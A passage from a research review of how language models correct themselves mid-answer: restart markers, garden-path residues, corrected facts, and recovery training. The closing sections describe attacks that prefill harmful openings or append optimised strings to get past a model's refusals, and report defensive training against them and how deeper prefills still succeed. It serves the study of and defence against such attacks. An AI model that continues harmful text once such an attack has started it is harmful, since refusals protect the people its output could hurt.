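(The steered rate is lower here than the 7.4% above because the control required long off-topic passages, which excludes answers that restarted early.) The unsteered model restarted more often, and its restarts almost always helped, so steering makes restarts rarer and less effective. Since the model also restarts without steering, a restart doesn't require it to detect interference with its states. The text, which a user could also read, can be enough to prompt one.

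The unsteered model also continued without an explicit restart in at least 86% of cases. It may have drifted back to the topic without one, but the judge didn't count such returns.

McKenzie and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on whether these words cause the reversal or report it, although they designed it to see whether prompting could strengthen the effect. They instructed the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Llama 3.3 70B's restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful ones from 3.8% to 14.8%, so about half of the restarts worked in either case. If restarts only reported corrections that were already under way, most of the additional ones should have failed. They succeeded nearly as often as the spontaneous ones, which suggests that the model had many chances to recover and that writing the restart let it do so.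 The instruction might also have made the model respond to smaller lapses, so this isn't conclusive.

### What keeps the answer on topic afterwards

After a restart, the steering still pushes the model off topic at every token, yet the answer often stays on topic. One explanation is that on-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 successful restarts and compared three kinds of steered text.

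| Text that the judge scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered text with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Steered text after an unsteered, on-topic passage as long as the text that had followed the restart | 30.4 |
| The model's own steered text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the restart raised it by about 46, so ordinary on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could be better context than a generic passage. It may also come from internal mechanisms that correcting triggers.

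Some of the difference may be due to selection. The 447 restarts were included because they improved the answer, but the on-topic passages did not have to meet that condition. Including failed restarts would have lowered the last figure. A fairer test of the marker's contribution would be to keep the model's text after the restart, delete only "Wait, I made a mistake!", and let the steered model continue from there.

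### A jump at "Wait"

If a model has settled on a correction before it writes "Wait", its states should already reflect the extra text to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate from a model's states how many tokens remain in its answer. The estimate normally falls as the answer proceeds. In Qwen3-4B's answers to school mathematics problems, it rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions without the word. The estimate rose at 95% of the occurrences of "Wait".

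The size of the jump says something about what came before. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens left if the next word is "Wait" and 100 if it is anything else. A good estimate made just before the next word is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

estimate before = P("Wait") × 200 + (1 − P("Wait")) × 100

If "Wait" was 90% likely, the estimate was already 190 and rises by only 10 when the word appears. If it was 10% likely, the estimate was 110 and rises by 90. A large jump therefore suggests that the states before "Wait" barely predicted it and that sampling the word lengthened the answer, which is evidence against the view that the word only reports a reversal already under way.

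The inference depends on a crude probe. In one illustrated case, its estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned to react to the word "Wait" itself, in which case the jump would not be evidence about the states before it. The sample is also small, with 55 "Waits" in 1,287 answers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote none in 1,313 answers to similar problems.

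### Reversals without words

Some models can change their answer before they write anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers trained it to stop after varying numbers of passes, so researchers can see what it would answer after each pass. When asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm".

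Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions and 30 passes for each. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes and a different one then led for at least three and was still ahead at the end. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It moved to the right answer 52% of the time.

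Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than without. Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but the two groups may contain different questions. Reversing also means abandoning the first guess, which was often the tempting wrong answer. Nearly half of the reversals still ended on a wrong answer.

So a reversal doesn't need a marker. This reversal resembles the inner check in Levelt's theory of speech, though, because the model hasn't yet written "fish" and has no written sentence to correct. Two other findings concern text already written. Theron's Qwen model recovered from at least a fifth of its errors without using any of the listed words. And when researchers suppressed the features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "However", it could still refuse using different words.

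### An experiment to separate cause from report

None of these studies blocks the markers to see whether the correction comes anyway. A study that did so could cut a model's own faulty sentences right after the wrong word. For each cut, the researchers would estimate three quantities by sampling many continuations:

- p, the chance that the model writes a marker next
- a, the chance that it ends up with the right answer if it does
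- b, the chance that it ends up with the right answer if it never writes one

Ignoring markers that come later in the answer,

overall success = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model writes a marker such as "wait" or "however" 30% of the time, and that when it does, it goes on to name Canberra 80% of the time. If it names Canberra only 10% of the time without a marker, it gets there 31% of the time overall, and blocking the markers cuts this to 10%. Most of the corrections then depend on the marker. If it names Canberra 75% of the time without a marker, it gets there about 77% of the time overall and still 75% of the time with the markers blocked, so most of the corrections would have happened without the marker.

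Measuring b would take care because a model that can't write "no" may write "sorry", "rather" or simply "Sydney, Canberra" instead. Someone would have to read a sample of the continuations to extend the list. The researchers should also try a neutral word in place of the marker, to find out how much of the effect comes from keeping the model writing, and repeat every test with the correct opening "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

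A marker could both cause the reversal and report it. To check, the researchers could apply Yang and Jia's belief probe at "Sydney", before any marker appears. If p is high mainly where the probe's score is low, the marker carries information about the model's state, even if the model also needs the word to reach Canberra. Theron's results suggest that the link between marker and state may be weak, at least in small models, because the doubt those models expressed had little to do with their errors.

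## Whether the abandoned course goes on shaping the text

A model that has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney, no, Canberra" continues with both cities in its prefix. Its states at "Sydney" stay as they were, while the later ones can encode that Canberra has replaced Sydney. The abandoned answer can still influence the next sentence if the model draws on the states at "Sydney", but not if it draws only on the later ones.

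The architecture alone doesn't determine whether an abandoned course goes on shaping the text, so researchers have to test it. Garden-path sentences are useful tests because the experimenter knows which reading the model has to give up, and at which word.

### Both readings at once

A model may represent the right reading of a sentence before it needs it. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma can follow if "the bill" is the object of "signed", and "was" can follow if it is the subject of a new clause. The researchers looked for the features that made each continuation more likely in Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B, two very small models.

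In Pythia, some of the features that favoured the comma were active on objects, and some that favoured "was" were active on subjects. When the researchers turned the subject features up and the object features off, and adjusted the features that mark the end of a clause, Pythia's usual preference for the comma reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. On the ambiguous fragments, more than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time. Giving up a reading may therefore partly involve shifting weight to another that is already active.

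Hanna and Mueller then asked Gemma questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." It answered 70.9% correctly for one type of garden path and 83.3% for another, where guessing would give 50%. If its answers had relied on its earlier reading of the sentence, the same features should have mattered in both reading and answering, but the overlap was 0.2% for the first type and 0% for the second. Many of the features behind the answers had nothing to do with grammar and simply promoted "Yes".

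The feature lists left out much of the mechanism, so the true overlap could be higher. A model's answer to a question about a sentence may reveal little about which reading its internal states represent. The text the model writes next is a better test.

### Priming the next sentence

People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, which psychologists call structural priming. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (2006), Roger van Gompel and colleagues used this habit to look for abandoned readings. After reading a garden-path sentence, participants completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object more often than they did after reading a version in which a comma prevented the misreading. The researchers concluded that the wrong reading stays active, either because it leaves a memory trace or because people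 don't fully reanalyse the sentence.

Ding (October 2026) applied the idea to 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. The model reads a garden-path sentence, called the prime, and then an unrelated target about, say, a nurse and a baby. The main measure compares two versions of the target with the same words and the comma in different places:

object preference = ln P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − ln P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

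In the first version, the nurse washed the baby, while in the second, "the baby" begins a new clause. If the abandoned reading of "hunted the deer" persists, the prime should raise the probability of the first version relative to the second.

A garden-path sentence also lacks a comma that most writers would include, and its verb often takes an object. Either feature could affect the target without any misreading, so a test needs several control sentences.

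| Prime | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | The garden path |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Same verb, but the comma prevents the misreading |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No comma, but "slept" can't take an object |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Shows what the comma does when no misreading is possible |
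| While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | The deer really is the object |
| While the man hunted they ran into the woods. | No comma, but "they" can't be an object |
| While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Contains "hunted the deer", but the grammar rules out an object |

The first four sentences give the size of what Ding calls the residue:

residue = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

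Each term is the average object preference after that prime. Suppose the four averages are 1.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The first bracket is then 1.1, which includes the effect of the misreading and any effect of having "hunted" rather than "slept". The second bracket is 0.4, which includes only the effect of the verb, since the comma rules out the misreading. Subtracting the second bracket from the first leaves a residue of 0.7. The effect of the comma itself also cancels out, because each bracket compares two sentences with the same punctuation.

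On the 93 sets of sentences used to develop the analysis, the residue averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural log probability), which roughly doubles the odds of the object version. The same calculation gives about 0.95 nats for the prime in which the deer really is the object, so the abandoned reading had 76% of the effect of a reading the model never had to abandon. The residue was positive in all 22 models tested on this set and clearly above zero in 21.

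Ding chose the formula after looking at the first two models, so results on other sentences are important. On 48 sets held back until the analysis was final, the residue was again positive in all 22 models, but the median was only 0.36 nats. On 42 sets from the experiments by Christianson and colleagues, it was positive in all 24 models, with a median of 1.05 nats. The direction of the effect was consistent, but its size varied a good deal with the sentences. The target never shared a content word with the prime, so the models weren't just repeating vocabulary.

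The last two primes in the table test other explanations. If the effect came only from a learned tendency to leave out commas, "they" should prime as strongly as "the deer". Replacing the comma sentences in the formula with the "they" sentences still left 0.47 nats, about two thirds of the original effect, so a missing comma can't account for most of it. The passive sentence tests whether the string "hunted the deer" is enough. Its median effect was 12% of the residue, but the figure was 45% in Llama 3.1 70B and above 50% in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In these models, part of the effect may come from reading those three words in isolation, in a way the sentence's grammar never allowed.

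When 12 models freely completed fragments such as "While the nurse washed," the residue also raised the share of completions with an object by an average of 5.0 percentage points.

### An opposite effect from the same sentence

Ding also measured how improbable "cried" was in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". A lingering preference for objects should lead the model to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed", making "cried" less probable. On average, the garden-path prime made almost no difference (0.05 nats), and in four models it made "cried" reliably more probable.

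The proposed explanation is that the prime has two effects, which roughly cancel on this measure. It leaves a residue, and it also gives the model an example of a new clause starting without a comma, which the model adapts to. Researchers who study human priming have a theory for each effect. In the first, people reuse a structure because it is still active. In the second, readers learn from a failed prediction, and they learn more when the prediction was further off.

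The two effects depend on different things, as those theories would predict. In all 22 models, the residue was larger when the model had more strongly predicted an object after "hunted". In 21 of them, the model adapted more when "ran" was less probable. But garden-path sentences differ in many ways at once, so Ding also kept the opening "While the man hunted the deer" fixed, so that a model built the wrong reading identically each time, and varied only what came next. The three models tested that had adapted before did so more when the continuation was less probable, while two models that hadn't adapted before still didn't.

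Adaptation was missing after sentences such as "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", where "the solution" is still part of what the student forgot even after the reader reinterprets the sentence. A small residue remained in 19 of 22 models. Perhaps models adapt only when they have to detach a phrase from its verb altogether.

### Where each reading is stored

To locate the two effects, Ding replaced some of the model's internal states for the garden-path sentence with states from the version with a comma, where the model had treated the deer as a subject from the start. One test replaced the states at "the deer", and another replaced those at "ran into the woods". In both, the rest of the garden-path sentence stayed in place for the target to draw on. If later text depends on the corrected states at the end of the sentence, the second replacement should matter more.

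| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | Residue left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 189% |
| All nine models tested, pooled | 37% | 101% |

The abandoned reading affected later text mostly through the states at "the deer", even though the states after those words were more recent and held the correct reading. In the two largest models, replacing the states at "the deer" removed nearly all of the residue, though the estimates are imprecise and up to about a fifth could remain. Replacing the states at the end of the sentence nearly doubled the residue in those models, presumably because this removed the adaptation that had been reducing it.

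The measurements on "cried" support this. Replacing "the deer" made "cried" more probable in all nine models, relative to the controls, and replacing "ran into the woods" made it less probable. So the old reading remained at "the deer", which the model had misread, and the new reading was at "ran into the woods", which forced the change.

Replacing the states could also have an effect simply by disturbing the model. To check this, Ding inserted states for "the deer" from another context in which the model had also treated the deer as the object. Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so the effect of a replacement depended on which reading the new states encoded. A probe could distinguish object from subject in these states with 96% to 99% accuracy, but shifting them along the probe's direction removed more of the residue than random shifts did in only three of seven models. The abandoned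 reading is evidently spread across more than one direction.

The words after a visible correction can therefore encode the right answer without displacing the wrong one. A backspace that erases the old states would avoid this problem, so Ding calls adding a correction a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects.

### Why the human percentages are misleading

In the first experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, people gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions after a garden path and 29.1% after the version with a comma, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. The 5.0-point difference in language models is not directly comparable, because it was calculated from four kinds of sentence rather than two.

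When Ding made the simpler comparison, the models appeared to do the opposite of what people do. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models used objects significantly less often after a garden path, and in Llama 3.1 70B the share fell by 17.6 percentage points. This happened because models imitate punctuation. Up to 29% of completions after a garden-path prime were themselves garden-path sentences without a comma, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried", compared with at most 2.4% after a prime with a comma. The first verb in these sentences has no object, so each one counts as evidence against the abandoned reading.

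Suppose that after a garden-path prime, a model writes 50 completions with an object, 29 garden paths and 21 others. After a prime with a comma, it writes 60, 1 and 39. The share with an object is then 50% after the garden-path prime and 60% after the comma prime. If the garden paths are left out, the shares are about 70% and 61%. In the actual data, leaving them out made the share higher after garden-path primes in all 12 models, by a median of 10 points. That figure isn't a fair comparison with people either, because completions were excluded according to how they turned out. The four-sentence contrast avoids the problem by matching the punctuation in advance. The human participants completed the fragments aloud, so they had no commas to imitate.

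Like people, models wrongly answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" more often after the garden path than after the comma version, especially when the misleading phrase is long. But the sentences with the most wrong answers weren't the ones with the largest residue. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that could answer the control questions. This fits the small overlap Hanna and Mueller found, and it means a model can correctly answer a question about the corrected sentence while the old reading still influences its grammar.

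### When a sentence corrects a fact

"Sydney, no, Canberra" replaces a fact, whereas a garden path changes only how the words fit together. Ding tested corrected facts with 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday. To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control text, the first sentence said the dinner was on Thursday, so that the word "Thursday" appeared in both versions.

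pull = ln [P(Thursday) / P(Monday)] after the correction − the same quantity after the control

The old value had a pull of between 0.6 and 2.3 nats in eight of nine models. In Llama 3.1 70B the pull was 1.88 nats, which multiplies the odds of "Thursday" by about 6.6. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the old value, as one would hope. Instruction training doesn't guarantee this, since the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B had a pull of 1.79 nats.

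Even with this pull, the models may usually have given the right day. If Llama 3.1 70B gave "Thursday" a 1% chance and "Monday" 99% after the control, the pull would raise "Thursday" to about 6%. Ding writes that eight models "still prefer a value after it has been corrected", but a measure of relative pull isn't enough to show that. A reader might never notice the effect in a single answer, but if a long text mentioned the meeting twenty times, a 6% risk each time would probably produce at least one error.

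The old value also reached the answer by a different route from the one the garden-path reading took. In most models, preventing the answer from attending to the first statement left the pull toward the old value intact, while preventing all later words from attending to that statement removed it. The correction itself was one of the places that passed on the old value, which makes sense because a model has to connect a correction with the statement it corrects. In Llama 3.1 70B, one of the exceptions, about half of the pull came directly from the first statement.

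Marking the statement as wrong in advance did little to reduce its influence. When Ding replaced the model's states for the statement with ones computed after the label "Mistake:", most of the influence remained, contrary to Ding's prediction. A model that reads "Mistake: The meeting is on Thursday" still has to represent Thursday.

In all of these cases, an experimenter wrote the correction and put it in the next sentence, and nothing in the models' training favours Monday over Thursday. After "Sydney, no, Canberra", what the model has learned about Australia would also favour Canberra, so "Sydney" might have less influence on the text that follows. But if the model wrote "Sydney" itself, something in its internal states led it to do so, and that may persist after the correction.

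### Taking an answer back and repeating it

In 2025, people found that asking a chatbot for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, could set off a long series of failed corrections. In an example from Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, ChatGPT presented a unicorn as the official seahorse emoji, broke off with "oops, no wait", and then offered a dragon. Claude Sonnet 4 offered a unicorn and a wave, rejected both, and still said that the emoji existed. Both models broke off and correctly rejected the wrong emojis, but they kept the false claim that a right one existed, so every new attempt had to fail.

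Tangermann blames the models' tendency to please users. That doesn't explain why the models responded as if a seahorse emoji existed, or why Google's AI Mode correctly said it didn't. Theia Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have learned the error from people who make it, or inferred that the emoji exists because many other sea animals have one. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a loop in which ChatGPT eventually found the right answer.

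Anthropic reported a case of what it calls "answer thrashing" in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing. While solving a geometry problem during training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area was 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and corrected itself several times, but its final answer was still 48.

The training data had the wrong answer for this problem, so the model had been rewarded for writing 48. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, before it wrote the first 48. The cause was therefore not the growing number of 48s in the prefix, and deleting them all from the model's working would have left the feature in place.

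In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the same behaviour with variable names in code and attributed it to memorised sequences in general, not just memorised answers. It estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, but it sometimes gives up and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic didn't see thrashing in an ordinary pilot of Opus 4.6, so it is a rare product of training rather than a typical correction.

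Failed text does sometimes seem to make matters worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that operate software by writing commands, and that often repeat a command that has just failed. Keeping the failed command in the prefix made the model more likely to repeat it. With the failure removed from the prefix, the model was back where it started and could make the same mistake again. An instruction not to repeat the command didn't reduce repetition. Blocking the exact command did, and the models then wrote different commands instead of rewording the old one. The test had only 24 tasks, but it suggests that a model may need information that an attempt failed without the attempt itself in the prefix.

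Correction markers can become part of what a model repeats. In an example from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B was trying to interpret a string of mixed characters when it wrote, "Wait, I'm stuck. Let's use a known mapping". It wrote this again 122 tokens later. The statement that it was stuck was accurate but did not end the loop, which continued for 19,011 more tokens until the model reached the length limit.

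### What to do after seeing a correction

A reader who sees "Sydney, no, Canberra" has good reason to look more closely at the sentences that follow. If the old answer still influences the text, this will most likely show in details that depend on it, such as a later remark that Parliament House overlooks the harbour. Such a detail is easy to miss because it doesn't repeat "Sydney". The text before the correction needs checking too, since the model may have retracted an answer but kept the assumption behind it, as in the seahorse answers.

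When the rest of the text matters, starting a new conversation that contains only the corrected fact is safer than adding another correction to the old one. Likewise, if a meeting listed in a model's instructions moves from Thursday to Monday, replacing "Thursday" is safer than appending a note about the change.

Starting again won't help if the error comes from training, as it did with the triangle. In that case, the reader's best protection was to check the working. Opus 4.6's final answer showed that the area was 24, then gave it as 48 on the next line.

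## Whether training teaches recovery or only its wording

Recovery training is meant to help a model recover from a bad prefix. Developers either show the model examples of text that goes wrong and is then corrected, or reward it for recovering on its own. This may improve the model's judgement of when it has gone wrong, or it may teach only a habit of writing "wait". A test that contains only mistakes can't distinguish between these outcomes.

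Testing a model on correct text helps show whether training has taught it to recover from errors or only to use the wording of recovery. Suppose a model retracts 20% of the wrong capitals it writes before training and 70% after. If it retracts 3% of correct capitals both before and after, it has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If that share rises from 3% to 53%, it has only become more likely to retract any answer, and it will often make mistakes such as "Canberra, no, Sydney" when naming Australia's capital.

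### Corrections in the training data

Ordinary fine-tuning data gives a model almost no chance to learn either the judgement or the habit needed for recovery. For *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui counted how often seven correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") appeared in collections of example answers.

| Collection | Markers in the median example | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
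|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, OpenHermes 2.5, Infinity-Instruct, UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 (each) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts, written by reasoning models | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3, written by reasoning models | 170 | 278 | 326 |

("But" is so common in English that the zeros would be surprising if the count included it in the middle of sentences. It may cover only capitalised words.)

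To find out whether this gap causes the self-correction blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts in two passes. This cut the blind spot by 76.0% on average. The table compares the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the same base model on 600,000 reasoning examples.

| Error set | Blind spot, Llama 3.1 8B | After 5,306 examples | DeepSeek's version |
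|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| School mathematics | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Harder mathematics | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The average reduction was 84.1% across this model and a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in the same way. On both mathematics sets, the larger model did slightly better when the error was in its own turn than in the user's.

The blind-spot figure for the small training run somewhat overstates its improvement. The blind spot is a ratio, so it also shrinks if the model gets worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. On school mathematics, accuracy on those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, possibly because longer working ran into the test's limit of 1,024 tokens. Had it stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35. Most of the improvement is still real, since accuracy with the error in the model's own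 turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter version improved whether the error was in the user's turn or its own.

More than 98% of the 5,306 examples were not about mathematics, because the long mathematical ones exceeded the length limit. The model therefore can't have improved by learning more mathematics, and Tsui concludes that it learned a general pattern of correcting itself. A control run on the same data suggests that the corrections account for a large share of the improvement. But the control's solutions still ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is itself a kind of correction.

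Even a general pattern could be a habit. Adding "Wait" is often enough to make a model without this fine-tuning correct an error, so a model that learned only to write such words after everything would also score well. The benchmark contains only errors, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned model would also abandon correct solutions.

### A test that includes right answers

Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 8B on right answers as well as wrong ones. They took the model's own answers to the birthplace and parent questions and added "is the correct answer" to the right ones and "is not the correct answer" to the wrong ones. The training set had 1,934 examples of one kind of question and 1,550 of the other. Training on these sentences teaches a true mid-sentence reversal, because the model has written only a name when it has to judge whether that name is correct.

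Their recall and precision figures imply the following rates on new questions. For each kind of question, the middle row shows the untrained model with "is" added after the name to force it to keep writing.

| Questions and condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, untrained | 25.8% | 2.8% | 23 |
| Birthplace, untrained, with "is" | 57.4% | 12.1% | 45 |
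| Birthplace, trained | 84.5% | 23.6% | 61 |
| Parent, untrained | 14.8% | 4.4% | 10 |
| Parent, untrained, with "is" | 14.3% | 2.9% | 11 |
| Parent, trained | 90.3% | 10.2% | 80 |

Training clearly taught the model to separate right answers from wrong ones on the parent questions. The gain on the birthplace questions is smaller than it looks, because more than half of it also appears when the untrained model only has to continue after the name.

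Training changed the model's internal states in a way consistent with better judgement. The belief probes from the earlier experiments separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately after training, although Yang and Jia had not retrained the probes. The old steering directions still worked. When Yang and Jia steered the trained model towards "wrong", it retracted every wrong answer and nearly every right one. When they steered it towards "right", its recall on the birthplace questions fell back to 28.5%. They conclude that training made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate but did not change the link between belief and retraction.

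This doesn't show that the model became a better judge of its answers in general. The test used the same two kinds of question as the training, so the model may have learned which sorts of names tend to be wrong answers to those kinds of question.

The false retractions would also matter a good deal in practice. Half of the test answers were wrong, a much larger share than in ordinary use. Suppose the model gave 1,000 birthplace answers and 950 were right. Before training, it would retract about 13 wrong answers and 27 right ones. After training, it would retract about 42 wrong answers and 224 right ones, so more than four in five of its retractions would be mistaken. A developer could presumably reduce the false retractions by training on a more realistic mix of right and wrong answers, though the model would probably then retract fewer of its wrong answers too.

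### What the base model already had

If training links existing internal signals to new behaviour, those signals should be detectable in the model before training. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for a signal linked to backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper defines backtracking as abandoning a line of reasoning or a candidate answer to try something else.

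DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B first wrote reasoning for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then fed the same text to the base model, which had no reasoning training, and recorded its internal states 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Subtracting the average state over the whole text from these states gave a direction that is stronger than usual shortly before a reversal.

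Adding this direction to the reasoning model's states while it wrote made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model had no effect. When Ward and colleagues repeated the procedure with the reasoning model's states, they got a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means identical). They interpret this to mean that the base model already represents something that precedes a good moment to backtrack, and that reasoning training taught the model to act on it.

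The base model's direction didn't work by raising the score of "wait", which counts against the idea that it only triggers the word. It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active throughout much of the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also increased backtracking, but less than the direction did. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model and believe they found one part of a larger mechanism.

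They counted "wait" and "hmm" as a share of all the words the model wrote, after checking that these words coincide with backtracking. A rise in that share doesn't show better judgement, because the model may not have backtracked at the right moments or reached more right answers. The experiment supports the claim that training builds on something that existed before the wording, but the model could still use it badly.

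### Training on staged corrections

McKenzie and colleagues provide the main evidence that training teaches only the wording of recovery. They tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B to recover while they steered it off topic. Without this training, the model almost never restarted an answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training examples, which began off topic, acknowledged the error with words such as "Wait, that's not right", and then answered the question. The model was trained only on the text from the correction onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. The researchers mixed these examples with ordinary answers in proportions from 10% to 90%. After each training run, they adjusted the steering strength so that first attempts were about equally bad, then collected around 1,400 steered answers.

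The model restarted more often when its training data contained more corrections, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't change. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the form of a correction without getting better at carrying one out, or that the steering, which continues after the restart, may limit how good any second attempt can be. They caution that they tried only one training recipe on one small model and never trained it while steering was active, which might have made restarts improve the answer more often.

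A constant success rate is also weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. If the model had learned to write "Wait" at random, the additional restarts should have succeeded less often than the few it made before training. They succeeded about as often, so more restarts produced more improved answers. Merely instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track had the same effect.

On the other hand, any rise in score counted as a success. If two attempts are equally bad, the second will score higher by chance up to half the time. To find out what the training taught, researchers could insert "Wait, that's not right" at random points in the untrained model's steered answers and compare the success rates. They could also run the trained model without steering and count how often it abandons an answer that was on topic.

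### Refusing after a harmful start

For harmful requests, the best-known recovery training comes from Qi and colleagues, whose 2024 paper argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. They explain the weakness by splitting the probability of a harmful answer in two:

p(harmful answer) = p(first token) × p(the rest | first token)

The probability that a model produces a harmful answer by itself is the probability that it begins one multiplied by the probability that it finishes one already begun. Training can make this product zero by reducing only the first probability to zero. If the second stays at 1, the model still finishes every harmful answer that someone else begins for it.

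To lower the second factor, they took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model saw the request and learned to refuse at once. In the other half, it also saw the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100, and learned to refuse from there. A second set of ordinary requests, with the model's own earlier answers, kept it from changing in other ways. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the training minimised

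loss = 0.2 × average of −log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × average of −log p(original answer | ordinary request)

Since k is random, the harmful text usually stops mid-sentence, and "I cannot fulfill your request" follows with no punctuation or connecting word. In this report's terms, the model is learning to break off. Qi and colleagues note that the resulting text isn't coherent English.

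The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer when part of one was already in place.

| Harmful tokens already in place | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model could therefore learn to abandon a sentence at almost any point in this range. The training also helped against attacks that don't supply the opening. In one such attack, a program chooses a string of characters to add to the request so that the model will comply. Its success rate on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The quality of ordinary answers fell only slightly, with the model winning 49.5% of comparisons against a fixed competitor after training, down from 51.8% before. Someone who can retrain the model on harmful examples can still undo the protection.

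All of these tests used harmful openings within the 100 tokens that the training covered. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested models with this training on much longer openings and found that the refusal rate fell steadily, to about 40% at 500 harmful tokens. For Gemma 2 9B alone, it was 47% to 61%, depending on the set of requests. The paper concludes that such training only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

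That conclusion is a little harsh, because Gemma hardly ever refused at this depth without the training. It had learned something that carried over to openings five times as long as any in its training. It also refused 12.8% of harmless requests with alarming wording, compared with 14.0% before, so the improvement wasn't simply due to refusing more often overall.

Still, the decline is hard to explain if the model had learned to judge harm. Five hundred tokens of dangerous instructions contain more evidence of harm than fifty, so a model that had learned this should refuse more often at that depth. It seems more likely that the model learned a skill tied to the early part of an answer, or that its judgement has less effect as the existing text more strongly favours continuing.

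### Deeper protection without recovery examples

Training may not need to show any reversals to have an effect deep inside an answer. Kumar and colleagues used pairs of complete answers, one safe and one unsafe, and changed only the order in which the model met them. They had the model answer each request before training and scored the pair by

margin = similarity of the model's answer to the safe one − its similarity to the unsafe one

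A large margin means that the model already tends towards the safe answer, so the pair is easy. Training moved from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, and the pool of pairs grew gradually within each stage. The method was standard direct preference optimisation, which compares the model with a reference version of itself, except that each stage used the previous stage's model as the new reference.

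The researchers started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed. When answers already began with a harmful opening, models trained on ordered pairs produced fewer harmful answers than models trained by the same method on pairs in random order.

| Model | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
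| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

They also measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer had become:

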